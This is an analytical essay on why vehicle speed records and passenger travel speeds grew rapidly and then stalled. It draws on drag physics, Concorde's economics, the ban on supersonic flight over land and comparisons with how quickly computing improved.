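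An electric car set the first land speed record, 63 km/h, in 1898. A steam car reached 205 km/h in 1906, and cars with piston engines, many from aircraft, raised the record to 595 km/h by 1939. Since late 1964, every record-holding car has used a jet or rocket engine, which pushes the car directly instead of turning its wheels. Andy Green set the current record, 1,228 km/h, in the jet car ThrustSSC in October 1997.

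The land speed record rose in bursts. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) identifies plateaus of 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970, which together make up 63 of the 99 years between the first record and the latest. The research group picked out the plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis, and counted the years after 1970 as flat even though a British jet car raised the record by just under 2% in 1983. The first two plateaus overlapped with the world wars, when few people were building racing cars.

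The three earlier plateaus in the land speed record all ended, the second when jet cars arrived, so a long plateau does not prove that a limit is permanent. But the current one has lasted 29 years, longer than any of them. A British team has been developing a car designed to reach up to 1,609 km/h since 2008 but has not yet broken the record.

### Records in the air and in space

The Wright brothers estimated their airspeed at 50 km/h in 1903, flying into a strong wind. The first official airspeed record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. Piston-engine aircraft reached 755 km/h in 1939, and jets set the records after the Second World War. The Lockheed SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, set the present record of 3,530 km/h in July 1976.

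Rockets went much faster. The X-15, a rocket aircraft released from a bomber in flight, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. Less than two years later, the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at 39,897 km/h (24,790 mph). In April 2026, four astronauts on Artemis II flew around the Moon and re-entered the atmosphere at nearly 25,000 mph, according to Space Daily's *The Artemis II rocket and spacecraft took nearly 12 hours to crawl* (2026). That figure is too rough to show whether they beat Apollo 10's speed, but any gain over those 57 years was less than 1%.

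Most of the newest speed records are for vehicles with new power sources. In August 2026 Green drove a car with a hydrogen-burning piston engine at 654 km/h, 3% faster than John Cobb's petrol-engined car of 1947. The fastest crewed electric aircraft, from 2021, is slower than the fastest seaplane of 1929. Both are achievements in clean propulsion, but neither raised the overall speed record for cars or aircraft.

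### Was the growth ever exponential?

The improvement rate over any period follows from the first and last values:

k = ln(q2/q1) / (t2 − t1)

The top speed of cars, for example, rose from 215 km/h in May 1922 to 595 km/h in August 1939, so k = ln(595/215)/17.3, or about 0.059. The table gives k for other periods of rapid increase.

| Record | Period | Speed (km/h) | Yearly rate (k) | Doubling time |
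|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains, steam to electric | 1829–1903 | 48 to 210 | 2.0% | 35 years |
| Electric trains | 1903–2007 | 210 to 575 | 1.0% | 71 years |
| Early cars | 1898–1906 | 63 to 205 | 17% | 4.2 years |
| Piston-engined cars | 1922–39 | 215 to 595 | 5.9% | 12 years |
| Early aircraft | 1906–13 | 41 to 204 | 23% | 3.0 years |
| Piston-engined aircraft | 1913–39 | 204 to 755 | 5.1% | 14 years |
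| Jet aircraft | 1945–65 | 976 to 3,332 | 6.3% | 11 years |

Most of these periods begin and end where the record was rising fast, which makes the rates look higher than they would over periods chosen at random. The records for cars and aircraft both rose very fast in the first few years, when the machines were crude and easy to improve. Extending the aircraft trend of 1906–13 to 1939 gives a speed of about 77,000 km/h, roughly a hundred times the actual record.

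A better test of exponential growth is whether the points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and aircraft speed records between 1913 and 1965 do. A line through the 1913 and 1965 records rises 5.4% a year, doubling every 13 years, and the official record was never more than 40% away from it. The record was a little above the line in the early 1930s, when governments were paying for racing seaplanes, and below it in the early 1950s.

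The airspeed record grew roughly exponentially for about half a century, about as long as Moore's law has lasted, but at less than a sixth of the rate. If the trend had continued after 1965, the record in 2026 would be about 90,000 km/h, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

More than one kind of engine produced that line. The piston-engine record, set at 755 km/h in 1939, stood for thirty years and had reached only 855 km/h by 2017, an average gain of 0.16% a year. Jets started a new S-curve just as the piston engine's was flattening. Cars followed the same pattern. The fastest wheel-driven car of 2018 was 15% faster than the one that held the absolute record in 1964.

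The envelope curve for the fastest crewed vehicle of any kind is steeper still. The record rose by 2.0% a year between the Rocket of 1829 and the electric railcar of 1903, by 3.6% a year from then until the piston-engined aircraft of 1939, and by 13% a year between 1939 and Apollo 10 in 1969. This was faster than exponential growth, because the percentage growth itself kept increasing. After 1969 the record almost completely stopped rising, and nothing in the previous 140 years of accelerating growth had suggested that it would.

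### How fast passengers travel

Ordinary travel improved more slowly and levelled off sooner. English mail coaches averaged about 16 km/h in the 1830s. A century later, in 1936, the Douglas DC-3 airliner cruised at about 330 km/h, and the Boeing 707 raised that to about 900 km/h in 1958. These round figures give

k = ln(900/16) / 128 = 0.031

or one doubling every 22 years. Passenger speed doubled fewer than six times in 128 years, whereas the number of transistors on a chip doubled 27 times in 55. Apart from the supersonic Concorde and, briefly, its Soviet counterpart, no airliner has since carried passengers much faster than the 707.

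The 1750–2020 comparison of operational speeds describes a similar history for many kinds of transport. Speed rises quickly while a technology is new and engineers are solving problems such as engine design. It then levels off until people abandon the technology, as they did with stagecoaches, clipper ships and ocean liners, or until something like the jet engine raises speeds again.

The speed of ocean liners increased by only 1.3% a year between 1838 and 1952. The steamship Sirius crossed the Atlantic westward in 1838 at an average of 8 knots (15 km/h). In 1952 the liner United States averaged 34.5 knots (64 km/h), which no liner has beaten. Within a few years, airliners were taking most of the passengers.

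Trains are the main exception to the levelling-off, because their service speeds have kept rising. Japan opened the first high-speed line in 1964 with a top speed of 210 km/h, which the German railcar had reached 61 years earlier. China began running trains at 350 km/h in 2008. Its railway operator has now finalised the design of the CR450, a train that is meant to run at 400 km/h and reached 453 km/h in tests, according to Xinhua's *China completes design finalization of world's fastest high-speed train* (2026). The CR450 has completed 600,000 kilometres of trials but does not yet carry paying passengers. When it does, the top service speed will have risen by 14% in about 18 years.

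Service speeds can also fall. China cut the top speed of its trains to 300 km/h in 2011 to reduce energy use and operating costs, and later restored 350 km/h on some lines. The Shanghai maglev, which used to carry passengers at 431 km/h, has run at no more than 300 km/h since 2021.

A larger change in China was in how many people could use fast trains. The country's first high-speed line opened in 2008, and by the end of 2025 the network was 50,400 kilometres long, about 70% of the world total, according to Xinhua. A traveller who switches from an ordinary train to an existing high-speed one gains far more speed than the CR450 will add.

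Wider access also explains why people's daily travel grew faster than vehicle speeds. Grübler, Nakicenovic and Schafer (1993), in *Dynamics of Transport and Energy Systems*, estimated that the average person in France travelled about 20 metres a day in 1800 and more than 35 kilometres around 1990. The 1800 figure is so low that it must leave out walking. They describe the increase as ten-thousand-fold, but their two figures give a factor of 1,750, or 3.9% a year. Much of the increase came from people who had once walked everywhere and now took a train, a bus or a car.

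### Forecasts that extended the curve

In 1964 an Austrian journalist, Gerhard Pistor, asked a travel agency in Vienna to book him a flight to the Moon. The agency passed the request to Pan American World Airways (Pan Am), then the best-known international airline in the United States, which accepted it. After Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968, Pan Am opened a waiting list and issued membership cards for a "First Moon Flights" Club. More than 93,000 people had joined by 1971, when Pan Am stopped taking names. The airline expected the flights to begin in about 2000, but it went out of business in 1991.

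Joining cost nothing, so the list is weak evidence of how many people would have bought a ticket, but it does show that the idea no longer seemed absurd. The human speed record rose from 1,434 km/h in 1947 to 28 times that by 1969, doubling every four and a half years. At that rate, people would have been travelling at about 4.5 million km/h by 2000, fast enough to cover the distance to the Moon in five minutes, so a scheduled flight taking two or three days was a cautious forecast by comparison.

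Grübler and colleagues made a more careful attempt, treating the history of transport as a series of systems that grow, saturate and give way to better ones. The world's railways, for example, reached a total length of about 1.3 million kilometres by the 1930s and had not grown beyond that by 1985. The researchers expected car use in rich countries to saturate too. Their candidates for what might come next included supersonic or hypersonic aircraft burning methane or hydrogen, maglev trains with superconducting magnets, and electric cars. They conceded that such a future might look unrealistic given the technology of the time.

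Electric cars have since become common, but no airline flies a hypersonic aircraft and no superconducting maglev carries paying passengers between cities. The forecasters' method worked well for identifying when an existing system was near the limit of its growth. To extend the envelope curve, however, they also had to assume that a faster successor would arrive, and the regular replacements of the past did not guarantee another.

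### What went on improving

According to the 1750–2020 comparison, once a kind of transport reaches its usual speed, its operators concentrate on efficiency, especially energy efficiency, to cut costs and reach more customers. The figures for cost, fuel and safety mostly support this.

The economists Edward Glaeser and Janet Kohlhase calculated that moving a ton of freight one mile by rail in the United States cost 18.5 cents in 1890 and 2.3 cents in 2001, in 2001 prices, an average fall of 1.9% a year. American air fares per mile, adjusted for inflation, roughly halved between 1978 and 2010. They fell partly because of better engineering and partly because the government deregulated fares in 1978 and new airlines began to compete on price.

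The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that new airliners in 2019 used 41% less fuel than those of 1970 to carry the same load the same distance, an improvement of about 1.1% a year. Smil found that the fuel efficiency of new American cars improved by 2.5% a year.

Efficiency has also plateaued in some vehicles. AI Impacts reports that the fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and stayed flat until at least 1970, when the data ends. The average pulling power of locomotives stopped rising in 1955. AI Impacts lists possible explanations that include physical limits and cheap fuel, which gives manufacturers less reason to improve efficiency.

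Safety improved faster than cost or fuel use. American roads had 24 deaths for every 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 and 1.26 in 2023, a fall of 2.9% a year, although the rate was lower in 2014, at 1.08. For airlines worldwide, Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague counted one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk halved about every nine years, while the speed of the aircraft hardly changed. Deaths per boarding are a better measure for aircraft than deaths per kilometre because most accidents happen near take-off or landing, so a longer flight adds little risk.

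Cars also became more reliable. Consumer Reports, an American magazine that surveys car owners, found in a later survey that five-year-old cars had about a third fewer problems than cars of the same age had in its April 2005 study. If the surveys were about five years apart, problems fell by about 8% a year, but two surveys are too few to establish a long-term trend.

Ships gained more from size than from speed. In *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, Nakicenovic (1986) estimated that the average American merchant vessel was about 100 times larger than in 1800. His own counts suggest a smaller increase. The fleet's total tonnage rose almost 100-fold, but the number of ships also doubled, from about 25,000 to almost 50,000 by 1970. The average ship therefore grew a little less than 50-fold, or about 2.3% a year. Steam replaced sail slowly. Steamers made up 1% of the fleet's tonnage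 in 1819 and did not pass 90% until the 1920s.

The largest single saving in shipping came from reorganising how cargo was handled. Dockers used to load sacks, barrels and crates one by one. In April 1956 the American trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 large metal boxes from Newark to Houston on the Ideal-X, a converted wartime tanker. According to Marc Levinson's history *The Box*, loading loose cargo on a medium-sized ship cost $5.83 a ton that year, while loading the Ideal-X cost less than 16 cents a ton. The ship was no faster, but it spent less time in port, and a lorry or train could take the boxes onward without anyone unpacking them.

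That 37-fold saving applied only to the cost of loading. Shippers did not get the full benefit until companies had agreed on standard box sizes, ports had bought cranes and unions had accepted the loss of dock work. Loading rates then rose quickly, from about 1.7 tonnes an hour for dock labour in 1965 to about 30 tonnes an hour for a container crew five years later. The improvement rate over those five years was 57% a year, higher than that of Moore's law, but a port can switch from loose cargo to containers only once.

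The final table puts these measures on the same scale. Each rate is the average k up to the latest improvement, and a fall in cost, fuel use or deaths counts as a gain. For comparison, a quantity that doubles every two years has a k of 35%.

| Measure | First value | Latest value | Years | Average annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | 41 km/h | 3,530 km/h | 1906–1976, none since | 6.4% |
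| Land speed record | 63 km/h | 1,228 km/h | 1898–1997, none since | 3.0% |
| Train speed record, including maglev | 48 km/h | 603 km/h | 1829–2015, none since | 1.4% |
| Atlantic liners, westbound record | 15 km/h | 64 km/h | 1838–1952, none since | 1.3% |
| Passenger speed, mail coach to subsonic jet | 16 km/h | 900 km/h | 1830–1958, little since | 3.1% |
| High-speed trains in service, on wheels | 210 km/h | 350 km/h | 1964–2008, none since | 1.2% |
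| Daily travel per person, France | 20 m | 35 km | 1800–1990 | 3.9% |
| Average size of US merchant ships | 1 | Almost 50 | 1800–1970 | 2.3% |
| US rail freight cost per ton-mile | 18.5 cents | 2.3 cents | 1890–2001 | 1.9% |
| US air fare per mile | 1 | About 0.5 | 1978–2010 | 2.2% |
| Fuel use of new airliners | 1 | 0.59 | 1970–2019 | 1.1% |
| Fuel efficiency of new US cars | 1 | 2.8 | 1973–2014 | 2.5% |
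| US road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | 24 | 1.26 | 1921–2023 | 2.9% |
| Airline deaths per passenger boarding | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1968–77 to 2018–22 | 7.7% |
| Problems with five-year-old cars | 1 | About 0.67 | 2005 to about 2010 | 8% |
| Cargo loaded per hour | 1.7 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 1965–1970 | 57% |

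## Why did vehicles stop getting faster?

Going faster takes far more power, mainly because of air resistance. For a vehicle near the ground, the force of the air against it is

F = ½·ρ·A·v²

Here ρ is the density of the air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre at sea level, and v is the speed. A is the drag area, which is the vehicle's frontal area multiplied by a coefficient that is lower for more streamlined shapes. Power is force times speed, so the power needed to overcome air resistance grows with the cube of speed:

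P = ½·ρ·A·v³

Take a car with a drag area of 0.65 square metres. At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, it needs

½ × 1.2 × 0.65 × 30³ = 10,530 watts

or about 10 kilowatts. Each doubling of speed multiplies the power by eight. The journey takes half as long, so the energy used per kilometre rises fourfold.

| Doublings | Speed | Power against air resistance | Energy per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
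| 0 | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 10.5 kW | 0.35 MJ |
| 1 | 60 m/s (216 km/h) | 84 kW | 1.4 MJ |
| 2 | 120 m/s (432 km/h) | 670 kW | 5.6 MJ |
| 3 | 240 m/s (864 km/h) | 5.4 MW | 22 MJ |
| 4 | 480 m/s (1,728 km/h) | 43 MW | 90 MJ |
| 5 | 960 m/s (3,456 km/h) | 345 MW | 359 MJ |

After five doublings of speed, the car would need more than four times the power of a Boeing 747-400ER, whose engines together produce about 78 megawatts at cruise, according to Ingenia's *What Price Speed* (2005). Chip makers doubled transistor counts every two years, or five times in a decade. While Dennard scaling lasted, the extra transistors needed no extra power.

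The figures in the last two rows are probably too low because the formula treats the drag area as constant. The speed of 960 metres per second is 2.8 times the speed of sound, and as a vehicle approaches the speed of sound, shock waves form around it and add to the drag. The Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights* (2018) explains that aircraft avoid cruising near the speed of sound for this reason, and that supersonic aircraft pass through it quickly.

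### Power, weight and speed

Engineers can avoid some of this cost by changing the vehicle. Gabrielli and von Karman (1950), in *What Price Speed?*, compared ships, cars, trains and aircraft by a single number:

ε = P / (W·V)

P is the maximum power of the engines, W the loaded weight and V the top speed. Power divided by speed is a force, so ε is the force needed to drive the vehicle as a fraction of its weight. It is also proportional to the work needed to move one ton one mile.

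They plotted ε against top speed and found that a straight line marked the lower edge of the data for single vehicles:

ε = 0.000175·V, with V in miles per hour

| Vehicle | Speed | ε | Line at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American freight train | 60 mph | 0.0025 | 0.011 |
| Truck | 60 mph | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Best airliners | 320 mph | 0.08 | 0.056 |
| Best propeller fighters | 400 mph | 0.118 | 0.070 |

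Trains can fall below the line because the front of the train meets most of the air resistance, and each extra carriage adds little.

Along the line, doubling the speed doubles the energy needed to move a ton one mile and quadruples the power per ton. Power rises more slowly than under the cube law because the traveller switches to the best vehicle for each speed. Within one type of vehicle, it can rise much faster. A ship makes waves, and the resistance they cause rises steeply at 30 to 40 miles per hour. Gabrielli and von Karman calculated that merchant ships near their top speed needed 6% more power per ton to go 1% faster. At that rate, doubling the speed would take 64 times the power. Two years later the liner United States set its Atlantic record at about 40 miles per hour.

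Unlike ships and cars, aircraft could climb into thinner air. At 10,000 metres the air is about a third as dense as at sea level, so an aircraft can fly 1.7 times as fast against the same resistance. Lift depends on density and speed in the same way, so the wings still hold the aircraft up. Gabrielli and von Karman pointed out that airliners went from about 200 to 360 miles per hour while the work per ton-mile fell. But their curves for aircraft turned sharply upwards between 500 and 600 miles per hour, as drag rose near the speed of sound. Swept-back wings delayed the rise a little, and the Boeing 707 and nearly every airliner since have cruised just below the speed at which it begins.

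The line describes the vehicles of 1950, not a law of physics. When researchers at Imperial College London redrew the diagram for Ingenia with vehicles from 2004, the best ships, trains and aircraft had all moved below the line. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, was well above it.

Another weakness is that W includes the fuel and the vehicle itself. The 1950 paper cites a design by H. S. Tsien for a rocket that would cover 3,000 miles at an average of 4,500 miles per hour. Its ε would be about 0.2, a quarter of the value on the line, which makes it look very efficient. But fuel would make up 80% of its launch weight, leaving little for passengers.

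### How much better can engines get?

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that no engine can turn all the heat it receives into work. The highest possible efficiency is

1 − Tc/Th

where Th is the absolute temperature of the heat source and Tc that of the surroundings. If fuel burns at about 2,300 kelvin and the outside air is at 300 kelvin, the limit is 87%. Ingenia gives efficiencies of 43% for marine diesel engines, 35% for gas turbines and 20% for steam turbines.

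A diesel engine's efficiency could at most about double, and in practice the gain would be smaller because the burning gas is at its hottest for only part of the cycle. Even doubling the useful power from the same fuel would add only 26% to a car's top speed, since the power needed rises with the cube of speed. By contrast, engineers could halve the energy use of an early 1970s transistor about 28 times before reaching Landauer's limit.

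The Carnot limit does not cap an engine's power. An engine can always produce more power by burning more fuel, as the aircraft and cars that hold the speed records do, but the vehicle has to carry the extra fuel and someone has to pay for it.

### A passenger has a fixed size

Chip makers avoided similar problems by shrinking their product, which they could do because a bit needs no particular size. But a car must be wide enough for a person to sit in and an airliner tall enough for people to board, which limits how small their drag area can be.

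Shrinking a vehicle would not even make it more efficient, because halving all its dimensions divides its weight by eight but its frontal area by only four, which doubles the air resistance per ton. Designers do better by making vehicles larger, as shipbuilders did. But doubling every dimension of a structure puts eight times the weight on four times the cross-section of material. Gabrielli and von Karman therefore suspected that the strength of materials relative to their density ultimately limited speed. They expressed this as the speed at which a spinning ring of each material would burst. It was 870 feet per second for structural steel and 1,715 for the best titanium alloy then in development, a gain of roughly one doubling.

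People also tolerate only gentle acceleration. Suppose a train gains and loses speed at 1 metre per second every second, about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity. It would take 16 minutes and 460 kilometres to reach 960 metres per second, and as long again to stop. On a shorter trip it would have to start braking halfway, so the journey time would be

t = 2·√(D/a)

where D is the distance and a the acceleration. For 400 kilometres this gives 21 minutes, however powerful the train. A train at 350 km/h already covers the distance in about 70 minutes, so even unlimited power would make the journey only about three times as fast. Higher acceleration helps slowly, since halving the time again would take four times as much.

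Vehicles also have to keep their passengers safe. Doubling a vehicle's speed quadruples its energy in a crash and its braking distance, whereas doubling a transistor's switching speed does not put anyone at greater risk.

### Concorde

Concorde is the best test of what passengers would pay for speed. The British and French governments developed it together, and it carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 at about twice the speed of sound. It flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours instead of seven. Its only rival, the Soviet Union's Tu-144, made 102 commercial flights before it was withdrawn in 1978, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2018).

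Nobody knows exactly what Concorde cost to develop. The official figure in 1976 was £1.46 billion, but the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of almost £4.3 billion, or about £29 billion in 2017 prices. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, six of which were prototypes and test aircraft. Air France and British Airways, both state-owned, took seven each, and every other customer cancelled.

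According to the Congressional Research Service, Concorde burned almost three times as much fuel per passenger-mile as subsonic aircraft. *The Other SSTs*, in Invention & Technology, puts its fuel use per passenger-mile at three and a half times the Boeing 747's. Oil prices had jumped by the time Concorde entered service, and it had little room for cargo, an important source of income on other long flights.

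Its speed did not make up for its small cabin. The Office of Technology Assessment (1980), in *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*, compared aircraft by the number of seats they moved per hour, multiplied by the distance:

| Aircraft | Introduced | Seats | Cruise speed | Seat-miles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 21 | 180 mph | 3,780 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 122 | 525 mph | 64,050 |
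| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 405 | 575 mph | 232,875 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 90 | 1,300 mph | 117,000 |

The 747 produced twice as many seat-miles per hour as Concorde at less than half the speed. An office that advised the US Congress noted that nearly all the gains in productivity since the first jets had come from larger aircraft. A faster aircraft flies more miles per hour of crew time and per dollar of purchase price, but not per gallon of fuel.

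In 2003 a return ticket across the Atlantic on Concorde cost £8,000, almost twice the first-class fare on a 747. Passengers paid about £4,000 extra to save seven hours, or £570 an hour. A study cited by the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that business travellers would pay 2.6 times their hourly income to save an hour in the air. At that rate, Concorde was worth the extra fare to someone earning about £220 an hour, or £440,000 for a 2,000-hour working year. This is only a rough guide because the multiple comes from travellers' choices in the 1960s and 1970s, but it suggests why the aircraft often flew less than half full.

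British Airways lost £10.4 million and Air France lost £36.7 million on Concorde in its first five years of service, even though the British and French governments had written off its development costs. The airlines said they made a profit in some later years. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed after take-off from Paris, killing 113 people. Passenger flights resumed on 11 September 2001, the day of the terrorist attacks in the United States, and demand for expensive air travel collapsed. Both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003.

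### The ban on supersonic flight over land

The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft merge into a sonic boom, which sounds like a thunderclap on the ground. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration tested public tolerance by having military aircraft produce 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026), the test helped turn opinion against supersonic airliners. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, the 2707, in 1971.

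Two years later, the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special permission. It limited speed rather than noise because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom. Other countries had similar rules, and Concorde's operators lost nearly half their planned routes.

The FAA now wants to replace the ban with a noise limit. Its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to let civil aircraft fly at any speed if the boom's pressure at ground level stays within 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a 20,000th of normal air pressure. The public comment period closed on 17 August 2026, and the ban was still in force on 25 August, according to DLA Piper (2026). A presidential order requires final noise standards by June 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that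 Congress has been considering a separate bill, the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act.

### New supersonic aircraft

The American company Boom Supersonic is developing Overture, an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers that would cruise at Mach 1.7. Its smaller test aircraft, the XB-1, has flown faster than sound six times without an audible boom on the ground. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) explains that at Mach 1.1 to 1.3, in the right weather, layers of the atmosphere bend the boom away from the ground. Overture would therefore have to slow down over land, but it would still fly 30 to 55% faster there than a Boeing 777.

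NASA is trying to weaken the boom itself. Its X-59, an experimental aircraft with a very long nose, first flew faster than sound in June 2026, and witnesses heard a quiet thump. This approach might allow higher speeds over land. Bernd Liebhardt of the German Aerospace Center doubts that it will be enough for the stronger booms aircraft make while accelerating or turning.

Boom has had to develop its own engine. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and three other large manufacturers declined to join, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026). *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that the company first ran the engine's core in November 2026. Boom plans to test a complete engine in mid-2027 and will sell the same core in gas turbines for data centres before any airliner uses it.

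Boom had planned for its supersonic airliner, Overture, to carry passengers in 2029 and now aims for 2030. United Airlines has a conditional order for 15 of the aircraft. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that 2029 was "not going to happen", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). If Overture enters service, it will fly from New York to London in about four hours, half an hour longer than Concorde took.

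Fuel use remains the main commercial problem for supersonic airliners. ICCT modelled a new one in 2018 and found that it would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as subsonic aircraft. Boom Supersonic objects that such studies compare its business-class seats with cabins that include economy class, and that they use hypothetical designs instead of its own wind-tunnel data. The first objection is fair, but the commercial problem remains, because even in ICCT's best case the supersonic airliner burned three times as much fuel per passenger as subsonic business class. Nobody can settle the second objection until Boom's airliner, Overture, flies.

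### Roads and tracks

Cars are held back by speed limits, which governments set mainly because of crashes. Many cars can already go faster than the law allows. A car that slows by 7 metres per second each second needs 64 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, but 257 metres from 60. It also travels some distance before braking, while the driver reacts, and a better engine would not shorten that reaction time. Raising the limits would also mean rebuilding roads with gentler curves and longer views ahead.

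For trains, the track is the larger expense. To keep the sideways force on passengers the same, the radius of a curve has to grow with the square of speed, so a line for 700 km/h needs curves with four times the radius of those on a line for 350 km/h. Such wide curves cannot follow a valley or go round a town, so builders need more tunnels and viaducts and have to demolish more buildings. Faster trains also wear out the track sooner and use more energy, which was one reason China slowed its trains in 2011.

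### Time on the ground

Travellers care about the whole journey, including the time they spend getting to the airport, queuing, boarding and collecting luggage. If this takes a fixed time T0, the total is

T = T0 + D/v

Assume four hours on the ground for a flight from London to New York:

| Flight time | Whole journey | Time saved by the last doubling | Reduction in the whole journey |
|---|---|---|---|
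| 7 hours | 11 hours | | |
| 3.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 32% |
| 1.75 hours | 5.75 hours | 1.75 hours | 23% |
| 53 minutes | 4.9 hours | 53 minutes | 15% |

Even an instantaneous flight would make the journey only 2.75 times as fast. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit on the speedup from extra processor cores. Faster aircraft help even less on short flights. The Congressional Research Service estimates that supersonic aircraft would save little time on trips under about 1,500 kilometres, and only about an hour between New York and Los Angeles.

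Each doubling of speed thus costs more than the last and saves half as much time. Yet people use extra speed to travel further. Ingenia reports that for three decades the average person has spent about an hour a day travelling while covering greater distances, so a cheap supersonic airliner could well create trips that nobody makes today.

### Physics or choice?

Vehicles in ordinary service are far slower than the record holders, so something other than an absolute physical limit stopped them from getting faster. The table shows which obstacle first limited each kind of vehicle.

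| Vehicle | Speed in service | Record | What stopped the increase first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean liners | 64 km/h | 64 km/h | Wave resistance, then competition from aircraft |
| Cars | 110 km/h on most motorways | 1,228 km/h | Safety and speed limits |
| Trains on wheels | 350 km/h | 575 km/h | Cost of track, energy and maintenance |
| Airliners | About 900 km/h | 3,530 km/h | Rising drag near the speed of sound |
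| Crewed spacecraft | No regular service | 39,897 km/h | No crewed missions beyond the Moon |

Physics was the first thing to limit the speed of ocean liners and airliners, which settled just below the point where resistance climbs steeply. The New Daily (2025) likewise attributes the constant speed of airliners, around 85% of the speed of sound, to the cost of the extra fuel needed to fly faster. Laws and drivers limited the speed of cars before physics did. The Earth's gravity largely determines how fast a capsule returning from the Moon hits the atmosphere, so Artemis II came back at about the same speed as Apollo 10. A crew could return faster from a more distant destination, but no government has paid for such a trip.

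Grübler and Nakićenović (1991), in *Evolution of Transport Systems*, put more weight on social factors. They argued that each transport system stops growing when it runs into market saturation, public opposition and environmental limits. They were describing the size of the systems more than their speed, and they underestimated how much people would keep using the old ones. They expected air traffic to grow by only another 60 to 80%, but it has since grown several-fold while aircraft speeds have stayed the same.

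Some people blame regulation and a loss of ambition for most of the stagnation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI comments on enabling supersonic flight* (2026) calls the American ban an "unnecessary barrier". The economic argument for this view is serious. The ban closed many of the best routes, so manufacturers had to spread development costs over the few aircraft they could expect to sell. It also gave them little reason to design quieter aircraft, since it applied regardless of noise. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that better technology could cut supersonic fares by 10%, and that the resulting growth in sales, from 100 aircraft to 175 in its example, would lower production costs enough to cut fares by another 7%. A ban that kept the market small could have prevented that process from starting. *Economic Supersonic Transport*, a conference paper, argues that travel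 at Mach 3 could cost up to 40% less than subsonic travel if the value of passengers' time is included.

But Concorde struggled even on the routes that stayed open. The Atlantic had no ban, many rich travellers and a crossing long enough to save hours, yet the airlines could not fill the seats. ICCT argues that most passengers care more about the fare than the time, and that even Aerion, which was developing a supersonic business jet for much richer customers, could not make the economics work. Airliners had also been flying at about the same speed for fifteen years when the FAA adopted its ban in 1973, which counts against regulation as the original cause.

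Regulation probably delayed a second generation of supersonic aircraft, and nobody can say how cheap they would be by now without that delay. But they would have carried passengers at most about twice as fast as today's airliners do. Overture's Mach 1.7 is exactly twice the airliners' Mach 0.85, and Concorde's Mach 2 was only slightly faster. Transistor counts have doubled 27 times since 1971, and no change in the law would have let aircraft speeds double that many times.

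## Why do some technologies improve so much faster than others?

A comparison of chips and vehicles alone cannot show which is unusual. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) compared 28 fields of technology, from electric motors to hospital scanners, and found that performance rose exponentially in all of them, at rates from about 3% to 65% a year.

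The group starts with a measure of what a technology does for its buyers, usually divided by something they give up for it, such as money, weight or space. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) gives the example of watts per dollar for solar panels. The researchers plot the logarithm of the measure against time and fit a straight line, whose slope is the improvement rate k. They collected 71 measures, according to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017).

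The table converts some of the rates to doubling times. Most of these rates come from *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020), which added two more fields. The freight figures come from *A Quantitative Analysis of Possible Futures of Autonomous Transport* (Benson, Sumanth and Colling, 2018).

| Technology | Measure | Years of data | k | Doubling time |
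|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical-fibre links | Data rate × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 65% | 1.1 years |
| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 1959–2007 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| Electronic computers | Calculations per second | 1943–2007 | 33% | 2.1 years |
| Passenger aircraft | Passengers × speed | 1926–1975 | 12% | 5.7 years |
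| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 9.5% | 7.3 years |
| Piston engines | Watts per dollar | 1896–1971 | 7.1% | 9.7 years |
| Combustion engines | Watts per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 5.7% | 12 years |
| Air cargo | Tonne-kilometres per dollar | 1954–2004 | 5.5% | 13 years |
| Electric motors | Watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Rail freight | Tonne-kilometres per dollar | 1890–2001 | 1.9% | 36 years |
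| Trucking | Tonne-kilometres per dollar | 1947–2001 | 0.6% | 116 years |
| Inland shipping | Tonne-kilometres per dollar | 2008–2018 | 0.4% | 173 years |

On this evidence transport improved exponentially too, but much more slowly. The straight lines fit well, accounting for at least 90% of the variation in 21 of the 30 fields. However, some of the series are very short, with only six data points for MRI scanners and five for fuel cells.

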